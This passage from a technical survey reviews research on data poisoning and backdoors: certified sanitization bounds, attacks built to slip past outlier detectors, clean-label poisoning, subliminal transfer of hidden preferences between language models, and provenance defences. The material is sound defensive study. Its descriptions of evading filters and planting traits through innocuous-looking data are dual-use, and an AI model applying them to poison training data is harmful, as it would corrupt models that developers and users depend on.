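A classifier is harder to analyse than a mean, because the damage depends on how the poisoned points change the trained model. Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to limit that damage for defenders who use data sanitization, which means removing suspicious points before training. Any sanitization rule defines a feasible set F, the points it lets through. An attacker gains nothing by adding points outside F, so the worst attack uses only points inside it.

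They studied two rules for two-class problems. Both use the centroid μ_y of each class y, which is the average of all inputs with that label.

- The sphere rule keeps a point if it is close enough to the centroid of its class: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.
- The slab rule looks only at the line between the two centroids, and keeps a point if it isn't too far from its own centroid along that line: |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y.

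The slab rule addresses the problem with high dimensions. A sphere allows the same distance in every direction, including the one that matters most for telling the classes apart, so the slab limits how far a point can go in that direction.

To limit the damage from every possible attack, Steinhardt and colleagues start with a fixed model θ. Whatever the attacker does, its εn points can't have a higher average loss under θ than the single worst point in F. (As in the poisoning game, ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points.) The defender then trains the model that has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total loss can't be higher than that of any particular θ. This gives

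worst test loss ≤ min over θ of [ average clean loss of θ + ε · max over (x, y) in F of loss(θ; x, y) ]

The bound is approximate. It assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the test loss, and that the clean points the rule discards have little effect on the model.

The calculation also produces an attack. The algorithm repeatedly finds the point in F with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the attack, and adjusts the model to reduce the combined loss. For losses such as the hinge loss, the damage from the resulting attack approaches the bound on large datasets. No attack can do much damage if the bound is low, and the defender usually has a concrete attack to examine if it's high.

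They tested this on support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The defender knew the true centroids of the clean data. Even when the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the number of clean points, the certified test error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4%.

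The result was different for IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative. Adding 3% poisoned data, or 750 reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender still knew the true centroids. The classifier had 89,527 features, one for each word, and most of those words do little to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that these irrelevant features make the feasible set larger without moving the two classes further apart. This resembles the 10,000-dimensional example, where features that each looked ordinary gave the attacker more freedom.

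### When the poison moves the filter

A rule that uses the true centroids is a fixed defence, meaning that the attacker's points can't change the feasible set. Real defenders don't know the true centroids, so they have to estimate them from data that includes the poison. This makes the defence data-dependent, and the attacker can use some of its influence to change what counts as an outlier.

On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, the attack raised the test error to 40%, compared with a certified maximum of 7% for a defender who knows the true centroids. On Dogfish, the test error reached 22%. The attacker put most of its points in one place, which moved the estimated centroid of a class and rotated both the line between the centroids and the slab. The poisoned points could then lie well outside the original feasible set and still pass both rules.

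These points were outliers relative to the clean data, but the defender had no clean data to compare them with. A small trusted set of examples would help, and a robust estimate of the centroids, such as the one from the variance filter, might also help. Steinhardt and colleagues call for robust outlier removal, but they didn't test the variance filter.

The attack requires a lot of poisoned data. With 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were safe, even when the centroids were estimated from the poisoned data. So an attacker who can write 3% of a dataset can't move the centroids much and has to get past the filter some other way.

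### Five detectors at once

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) limited the attacker to 3% poisoned data and tested five detectors, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class. The attacker didn't know which detector the defender would use, so an attack counted as a success only if it significantly raised the error against all five.

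| Detector | What it discards | How the attack gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere rule) | Points far from their class centroid | Stays inside the limit |
| Slab | Points far from their centroid along the line between centroids | Stays inside the limit |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clusters the points and picks ones the poisoned model will fit |
| SVD | Points far from the few directions that explain most of the data | Clusters the points |
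| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Clusters the points |

Clustering works because three of these detectors score a point partly by whether other points resemble it. The nearest-neighbour detector flags a single point far from everything else, but not six copies of that point, since each copy has five neighbours at distance zero. A big enough cluster can also produce one of the main directions that the SVD detector treats as normal.

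Koh and colleagues proved that poisoned points can be clustered without becoming less effective. For a support vector machine with two classes, two distinct points are enough, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. A poisoned point's effect on a linear model is proportional to its features, so many points with the same label have the same combined effect as copies of their average. If the feasible set for each class is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points), that average also passes the filter. The proof assumes that the feasible set stays fixed and allows fractional copies, but clustered attacks worked in practice too. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could then add a little random noise to each copy.

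The L2 and slab detectors are harder to evade with clusters of poisoned points, because poisoning 3% of the data barely moves the centroids. To get past these detectors, the attacker treats their limits as constraints and searches for the most harmful points that satisfy them. The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate attack changes the trained model. Koh and colleagues developed three faster approximations. One of them raised the error on the Enron spam dataset to 17% in 27 seconds, while another took 286 minutes to do the same.

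Their most effective attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24%, using about 124 poisoned emails alongside 4,137 clean ones. On IMDB it raised the error from 12% to 29%. The attacks did much less damage on the image datasets. Another of the three attacks raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7.

The detectors stopped all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested, because those attacks weren't designed to evade a defence. The L2 detector was essential, since without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors added almost nothing against the new attacks. Outlier removal therefore limits even an attacker who plans for it, but on the text datasets the limit was too loose to prevent serious damage.

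This attacker is strong because it knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and unlike the SpamBayes attacker, it can choose the label of every point it adds. The poisoned emails only have to be valid lists of word counts, so they needn't contain any grammatical sentences. A person reading them might spot them at once, but few organisations have someone read all their training data.

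### Why low loss and regularization didn't help

The loss detector can miss poisoned points because the defender trains the model on them along with the clean data. Poisoned points have to contradict the clean data to damage the model, so a model trained only on clean data should fit them badly. But if the attack succeeds, the defender's model has already learned to fit them, and some of the clean points have high loss instead.

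Before building their attacks, Koh and colleagues chose a target model, which they call the decoy. A good decoy makes many mistakes on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a few poisoned points couldn't make the defender learn it. They found candidates by training models on the clean data plus mislabeled test examples. The attacker then uses only poisoned points that the decoy fits well. If the defender's model ends up close to the decoy, these points have low loss and pass the loss detector. An older attack without a decoy raised the error on Enron to only 10% against that detector, while the version with a decoy evaded all five detectors and raised the error to 24%.

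The loss detector did better when the attacker was wrong about the defender's training method, since a point that fits the expected model well may fit a slightly different one badly. For example, the detector greatly reduced the damage when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected.

Regularization, another possible defence, adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that keeps the model's parameters small and so limits how much any single point can change them. Koh and colleagues kept the attacks the same and varied the defender's λ from a tenth to ten times the value the attacker expected. For attacks against the L2 detector, test error generally rose as λ increased.

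Their explanation is that a heavily regularized model has less freedom to fit both the clean data and the poison, so its predictions on clean data get worse. A more flexible model can fit a small cluster of odd points without changing much elsewhere. This also suggests that the attacks don't rely on overfitting, since regularization would then have weakened them. Stronger regularization did sometimes help the loss detector catch more poison, again because the defender's model no longer matched the one the attacker had planned for.

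### More points, closer in

Because the largest possible shift is ηr, an attacker with ten times as many points can place them ten times closer to the centre and cause the same shift. This matters most when extra points are easy to add, as when thousands of sensors share a vulnerability.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied this trade-off in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Their attacker maximises

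α · (damage to the model) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and the best points lie at the edges of the allowed range. As α falls, they move in towards the clean data. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence it will face.

TRIM, one of the defences tested, repeatedly fits a model to the points with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. In a simple example with one input feature, the attack merely limited how extreme the poisoned values could be. TRIM then discarded several clean points and none of the poisoned ones, and its fitted line was further from the true line than one fitted to all the data would have been.

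The same thing happened on real data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. When the attacker put most of the weight on avoiding detection (α = 0.1), most of the defences gave worse predictions than no defence. One of these was SEVER, which looks for outliers in how the training points affect the model, much as the variance filter does in the data itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind SEVER's proofs usually fail in practice. The theory also allows more damage as the attacker's share of the data grows. If only the variance is limited, a 20% share allows an error of about √0.2, or 0.45 standard deviations, before constant factors.

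Without any defence, attacks that stayed closer to the clean data (lower α) did less damage. A negative result for a defence shows that it did more harm than good, but the total harm could still be smaller than from a cruder attack on an undefended model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose replacing earlier defences with BayesClean, which rejects points based on how uncertain the model is about its predictions. They report that it improves on those defences when a stealthy attacker has many points.

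### Which datasets resist poisoning

The experiments so far differ more by dataset than by attack or defence. Ones and sevens are hard to poison, and spam is easy. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why, and their answer comes down to three properties. A linear classifier multiplies an input by a vector of weights w, so only the position of each point along w affects its prediction. Along that direction, they measure

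- the separation, which is the distance between the averages of the two classes;
- the spread, which is the standard deviation within the classes;
- the size of the feasible set, from one end to the other.

They proved that under the best possible attack the error satisfies

error ≤ clean loss + ε · ℓ(size)

where the clean loss is that of the model trained without poison, and ℓ(size) is the loss for missing by the full width of the feasible set. For the hinge loss, ℓ(size) is 1 + size. If ε is 3% and the size is 4, the poison can add at most 0.15. Classes that are far apart and tightly grouped keep the clean loss low, and a small feasible set keeps the second term low. This has the same form as the limit in one dimension, a share times a distance, but the distance that counts is along the direction the classifier uses.

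Suya and colleagues tested whether these properties predict real results by running the best available attacks, with 3% poison, on undefended support vector machines. Adult is the US census dataset used earlier to study attacks on subpopulations. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Increase from poison (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
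|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the datasets that resist poisoning and very low for the two that don't. The ratios count only test points that the clean model got right, which makes a real difference only for Adult. Error on clean data is a poor guide to how easily a model can be poisoned, so a defender can't conclude from good test accuracy that a model is hard to poison. The classifier for Filtered Enron makes almost no mistakes on clean data but is the easiest to poison, while Adult has a high clean error that poisoning barely increases.

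These properties also help explain why sanitization has such uneven results. When Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab rules to Enron, the feasible set shrank roughly tenfold, which increased the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11. But the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the rules, so removing outliers prevented only about a fifth of the added error. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at about 1.18, so the two classes still overlapped heavily in the direction the classifier used. Dogfish has a lower ratio of separation to size than the defended Enron but lost far less accuracy, which suggests that overlap was the bigger problem for Enron.

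If so, better features may help a defender more than a stricter filter. Suya and colleagues tested this with photographs of trucks and ships. They used neural networks of varying quality to turn each photograph into a list of features, then trained a linear classifier on those features. Better networks separated the two classes more, relative to both the spread and the size of the feasible set, and poisoning did less damage as these ratios rose (the correlation with each was −0.98). But the networks had to be free of poison, and anyone who downloads one from the web has to trust whoever trained it.

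The evidence for these three properties is a correlation across a handful of datasets, supported by an exact analysis of a one-dimensional case and a general upper bound. It covers linear models and attackers who want to raise the average error. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for a single input, or to plant a backdoor, needs a much smaller change to the model and may succeed even on a dataset like MNIST.

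## Poisoned data that looks like clean data

An attacker who wants to get one photograph misclassified, or to plant a trigger, can do so while barely changing how the model handles ordinary inputs. The limits in the last section tie average damage to distance, so they mostly don't apply to these attacks.

Suppose a linear spam filter has 100 features, and the last one is zero in every clean email. The weight on that feature then has no effect on how the filter scores clean emails. An attacker adds a few emails with a 1 in that feature, all labelled "legitimate", and training gives the feature a large weight. Spam with a 1 there now gets through, while the scores of clean emails barely change. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that even the error on the poisoned training set stays low.

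In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of points outside the clean data that a model can label arbitrarily while still getting the clean data right. They prove that some natural learning problems allow no successful backdoor. Large neural networks, however, have a lot of memorization capacity.

Whether this kind of poison has to be "far" from clean data depends on which of four things the word means:

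- Far from any clean point: no genuine example looks much like it.
- Far in a learned representation: it looks ordinary, but the features that a trained network computes from it are unusual.
- Far as a group: each example is plausible, but together they have a different distribution from clean data.
- Far in effect: training on it makes the model do something that clean data wouldn't.

### A dog with the features of a fish

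In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example carries a label that a human would call correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this to a classifier that tells dogs from fish. Their attacker wants the classifier to call one particular photograph of a fish, t, a dog, and can't alter that photograph. It takes an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and looks for the image x that minimises

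‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of 2,048 features that the network computes just before its final decision. The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets their relative weight. In one version, no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person who labels the image calls it a dog.

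The developer then trains the network's final layer on data that includes this image. To label the image correctly, the classifier has to put it on the dog side of the decision boundary, even though its features are nearly the same as the real fish's. This rotates the boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the fish ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack on 1,099 different targets, each time with a single poisoned image among 1,801, and it always worked. Accuracy on other photographs, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

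This was an easy case for the attacker. The final layer had more weights than there were training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned ones. The attacker also knew the network that computes the features, though not the training data. Knowing the network is plausible because developers often download such networks ready-made.

When training adjusts every layer, one poisoned image isn't enough, because the early layers change until the network again gives the poisoned dog image the features of a dog. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to succeed about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. *MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated clean-label poisoning of networks that the victim trains from scratch.

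The poisoned image is labeled "dog" and its pixels are very close to those of a clean image, but in the network's learned representation it lies among images of fish. A defender with a clean copy of the network could look for examples whose features don't match their labels.

### Hats and tennis balls

Many defences against backdoors look for outliers in a learned representation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) questions whether poisoned examples are outliers in any general sense. Robust statistics works because it assumes something about the clean data, such as the known variance that the variance filter relied on, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

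Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the altered dataset tended to label pictures of other things as cats once someone added a hat. A photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious that a detector should remove it.

Khaddaj and colleagues' other example needs no poisoning. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier choose that class. By most definitions this is a backdoor, even though nobody planted it, because a small pattern switches the prediction to a class the attacker wants. They cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where deer antlers make a classifier more likely to predict "deer".

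So the data alone doesn't show that the hat is a trigger and the ball is a natural feature. The difference is who put each one there and why. Any defence that uses only the data must therefore make assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by those assumptions.

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a learned representation | A defence-aware attack can suppress the separation |
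| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The hat is large and looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | Clean-label examples can help, because their labels are right |
| Clean data has features that are enough for good accuracy and that each occur in more examples than the attacker controls | Many useful features are rare, so the resulting guarantees cover only a few poisoned examples |

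The first assumption holds for most published attacks. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this for a diverse set of them, then designed attacks for which it fails. Koh and colleagues' attacks evaded detectors for linear models in the same way. Poisoned data is commonly far from clean data in a learned representation when nobody designed the attack to avoid this, but that distance isn't a general property of poisoned data.

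### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) measure how confidently a model gives examples with that feature their training labels, when exactly k other examples in its training set have the feature. The feature's strength is what one more example adds:

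s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, because each extra picture helps the model a lot. Grass is a weak one.

The argument for this assumption is that a backdoor can hardly work without it. The model shouldn't respond to the trigger if the training set has no poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, but it should respond reliably if there are p of them, so g(p) is high. The average strength over those p steps is (g(p) − g(0))/p, so the strength must be large for at least one of them. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove one and keep the other.

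To measure strength without knowing the feature in advance, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training example affects each prediction. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another, removed the 10% of the data that turned up in such groups most often, and retrained. (For one attack they used smaller subsets and removed 20%.)

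They tested this on eight attacks, four of them clean-label. Without the defence, the models' accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. With the defence, it was between 83% and 85%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in a learned representation, left accuracy on images with the trigger at 31% or lower against three of the four attacks that used wrong labels.

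An older method that relies on the third assumption in the table did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight cases. But against one clean-label attack, it reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the new method. Based on the table, one would expect this kind of attack to cause trouble.

The new assumption failed in one attack, which poisoned 5% of the training set. Half the set still contained more than enough poisoned examples for a model to learn the trigger, so adding another made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this, but a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several settings. Training 100,000 models is also infeasible at large scale.

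### Text that carries a hidden preference

In subliminal learning, one language model passes a trait to another through data that looks harmless. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. In one example, a teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers starts to prefer owls too.

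Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this when both models start from the same parameters. Suppose, for example, that the loss is squared error and the teacher's parameters are the student's plus a small change Δ. Their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each parameter. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about.

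*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that students pick up a teacher's preference from its faithful paraphrases of other text, not only from numbers. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

The theorem doesn't cover a teacher and student from different model families, and many early attempts at transfer between families failed. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures, which numbers mostly couldn't do. The attack by Draganov and colleagues also works across families. In it, a model told to love Catholicism writes short answers that never mention Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn the same associations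 between a subject and subtle habits of wording, but they haven't identified which habits matter.

#### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues gave their defenders two levels of information. Some knew only that someone might have poisoned the data. Others knew the target, the method and the model that wrote the answers, and had seen examples. The 11 data-level defences were

- removing 10% of the examples at random, as a control;
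- a filter for unusual word frequencies, in an uninformed and an informed version;
- a language model that judges which examples look suspicious, also in both versions;
- having another model paraphrase every answer;
- four outlier detectors that work on a numerical representation of each example (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest);
- a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets.

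The judge caught every poisoned example in the older attacks it was tested on. But against the new attack, neither the judge nor the word filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about how often they flagged clean data.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the remaining data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

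| Target | Random removal (%) | Informed judge (%) | Paraphrasing (%) | Trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
| Ronald Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 | 56 |
| Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 | 36 |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from judging and paraphrasing marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the attack's effect by more than half for three of the four targets in this model. But paraphrasing worked less well on the larger GPT-4.1, and no defence consistently removed the attack's effect. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so gaps of ten points may be noise.

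The trained classifier had to label data as clean or as one of the four poisons, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single answer is therefore very weak evidence. But over 1,000 answers that gap is about eight standard errors, so a defender with examples of this exact poison could probably tell that a whole dataset was poisoned without knowing which answers to remove. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the attack, Draganov and his co-authors admit that "we don't actually know what the poison is".

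Audits of the trained model did better in some cases. When auditors asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judge found something odd in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the unpoisoned one. Direct questions worked much less well on models that favoured Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan, since an auditor has no reason to bring Reagan up.

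#### The price of stealth

The main limit on this attack's realism is how much of the training data the attacker must poison. Draganov and colleagues used datasets that were 100% poisoned, except where they state otherwise, and the attack seems to depend on the poisoned share. Someone who posts comments or edits Wikipedia can't poison nearly that much of a dataset. A company that supplies synthetic training data could, and so could a developer whose own teacher model has an unnoticed trait.

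A fully poisoned dataset is also an unfair test for outlier detectors, because they need a clean majority to compare the poison with. This doesn't explain all the failures, since the informed word filter had a clean version of the data to compare against, and the informed judge and paraphrasing still failed in the backdoor experiment, where half the examples were clean. But these results aren't evidence that an attacker who controls 0.1% of a dataset could be as hard to detect and as effective.

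### What a successful attack can't avoid

If a poisoned dataset had exactly the same distribution as a clean one, training on it would produce the same models with the same probabilities, and the attack would achieve nothing. So the poisoned examples, as a group, have to differ from clean data, unless the attacker settles for a natural backdoor like the tennis ball.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, make this more specific for triggers. Let p(x) be the density of clean inputs at x, q(x) the density of inputs with the trigger, and η the poisoned share of the training set. Suppose clean data never gives x the attacker's label. An ideal classifier trained on the mixture will prefer that label only if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones at x:

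ηq(x) > (1 − η)p(x)

If 1% of the training data is poisoned, inputs with the trigger must be more than 99 times as dense as clean inputs in the region they occupy. The attacker therefore has to place them where clean data is sparse, but the change to each image can still be tiny. Wang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 out of 255.

After defenders fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data, these backdoors still worked between 31% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 14% for the other attacks tested. Clean data can't correct a model in regions where clean examples are rare.

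The argument is about an ideal classifier, and real networks can be fooled with less. Still, it fits the other cases well. Few photographs of dogs or cars include a hat, and no other photograph has the same features as the one fish that Shafahi and colleagues targeted. A general love of Catholicism does not occupy such a sparse region, which is consistent with that attack's success depending on the share of data that is poisoned.

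A statistical test could find a difference between groups. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that for a broad class of trigger attacks such a test exists, runs in polynomial time and does better than guessing. The test takes two datasets and builds, for each, the set of examples that would look typical beside that data. If each set covers 95% of new clean examples and the datasets are independent and untampered with, a new clean example falls in both sets at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. A much lower rate suggests tampering.

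This doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because here the defender has data collected from the same source before the attack. With an older copy of ImageNet, a sudden increase in cats wearing hats would be easy to notice, whether or not an attacker caused it. The tennis ball would still go undetected, since nothing about it changed. The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only classification and leaves out attacks that add examples instead of altering them, and "better than guessing" can be far from useful.

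A successful attack can therefore use poisoned points that are close to clean ones, including in any particular learned representation. The poison must still change the model's behavior, and to do that it must differ from clean data as a group. A defender may not be able to detect either the difference or the change in behavior, because the difference may be too faint or too complicated for any practical test, and the behavior may change only when someone uses the trigger.

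Egan and colleagues look for the effect in the model's parameters instead of its answers. They have a suspect teacher write several datasets for different tasks. They then train a copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how its parameters change. A hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning each task's skills should vary. Roughly, their method divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change. A trait that adds 1 on average to each update, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 1/0.01 = 100, while a coding skill that adds 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, scores 10/25 = 0.4.

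The method then exaggerates the highest-scoring direction to show which topics appear in the model's output. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, this recovered hidden preferences for animals without prior information about them, and removing the direction suppressed them while barely affecting performance on the tasks. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret it. It also needs several varied datasets from one teacher, which a developer who has downloaded a single poisoned file won't have.

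### When the attacker trains the model

There are proofs that backdoors can be undetectable, but they assume an attacker who trains the model, not one who only supplies data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a client hires a dishonest trainer. In one construction, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid digital signature, which only the trainer can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one by queries alone. For some types of model, a backdoor can be undetectable even if the client can inspect all the parameters.

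Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version that holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. It applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n input values into m. The trainer chooses a secret change z and draws the random numbers so that adding z to any input hardly affects the output. The distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million values into 100, the difference is about 0.01, so even the best possible test could do only slightly better than guessing.

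In this construction the training data is identical in both cases, so even a perfect data filter would find nothing. But an attacker who only poisons an honest trainer's data can't choose the network's random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies a different attacker, who edits the parameters of a finished model. These results are good reasons to distrust a model from a stranger, but they don't show that anyone can poison a dataset undetectably.

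### Checking where data came from

If a trigger differs from a feature only in who put it there, it makes sense to record who contributed which data. Provenance defences do this, and they don't need poisoned data to look unusual.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a simple form of this. The creator of a dataset hashes each example together with its label, then hashes those hashes, until a single hash represents the whole dataset. The creator signs and publishes that hash. Changing even one label changes the final hash, so the training program stops. Checking one example in a dataset of a million takes about 20 hashes. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a standard way to attach such tamper-evident records to datasets and models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that admits a dataset or model into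 a company's systems only after verifying the claims about its origin.

Unlike hashes of single images, a signature on the whole dataset also protects against later deletion or relabelling of examples, but not against examples that an attacker added before signing. For example, a malicious Wikipedia edit included in an official snapshot still has valid provenance. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines the same weakness in the stored memories of AI agents, where a memory can be harmful even if its source is labelled correctly.

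A signature on a dataset also doesn't prove that the trainer used it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses provenance to establish which datasets are eligible and cryptographic proofs to show which batches the trainer used. *Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to reduce the computation such checks need by verifying a random sample of the training process. It also tries to show that particular data was not used. To guard against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, the verifier would have to check where the random numbers came from as well as the data.

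Provenance looks most useful for text written by other models, the kind of data on which filtering has done worst. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. Testing one model is much easier than finding a hidden preference in 52,000 short answers, although the tester still has to think of the right questions. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of whole datasets and of the finished model. Provenance is much less useful for text from the open web, because a developer who knows only that a comment came from an anonymous stranger can't tell whether to trust it.

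## What changes an attacker can make to inputs at test time

In an evasion attack, the perturbation set is the set of altered inputs the attacker can submit to the trained model. Image researchers mostly use a set that is easy to compute with but describes few real attackers. For malware, network traffic and spam, the limits depend on what the input must still do after it gets past the model.

### Norm balls

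The standard perturbation set around an input x contains every x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ r

where r is the largest change the attacker can make and p selects a way of measuring it. Researchers call this set a norm ball. The attack succeeds if the ball contains an x′ that the model labels wrongly, and the correct label for x′ is simply the one that x had.

A 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph of a cat has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so x is a list of 150,528 numbers. Image files store these numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A common choice is the l∞ norm with r = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 steps on the original scale. This small ball contains up to 17^150,528 images, a number with about 185,000 digits. A person would see the same cat in all of them, perhaps with a little grain.

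The ball excludes the photograph rotated by a few degrees, because rotation changes the pixel values by far more than 8 steps wherever dark fur meets a bright wall. It also excludes the photograph with a small sticker on it and every other photograph of the cat.

Other norms allow different changes. The table compares slightly brightening the whole picture, by 8 steps, with adding a 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each value it covers by half the scale.

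| Norm | What it measures | Brightening | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | The largest change to any value | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| l₂ | Straight-line distance | 12 | 17 |
| l₁ | The sum of all the changes | 4,722 | 600 |
| l₀ | The number of pixels changed | 50,176 | 400 |

The sticker is the bigger change under l∞ and l₂ and the smaller one under l₁ and l₀. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) compared successful attacks under l₁ and l∞ limits and found that none of the images from either kind of attack met the other's limit. Robustness under one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness under another.

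None of these norms measures what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it is a large change under all of them. *SCOOTER* (2025) took the more direct approach of asking people, and collected 17,300 ratings of images from six attacks. These attacks go beyond the usual norm limits because they recolour a picture or regenerate it with an image generator.

### Whether attackers need to be invisible

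In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences limited changes to norm balls, often on the grounds that invisible changes are a security risk. They asked which real attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and sorted attackers into five classes by how much freedom they have.

| Class | What the attacker can submit | Example |
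|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
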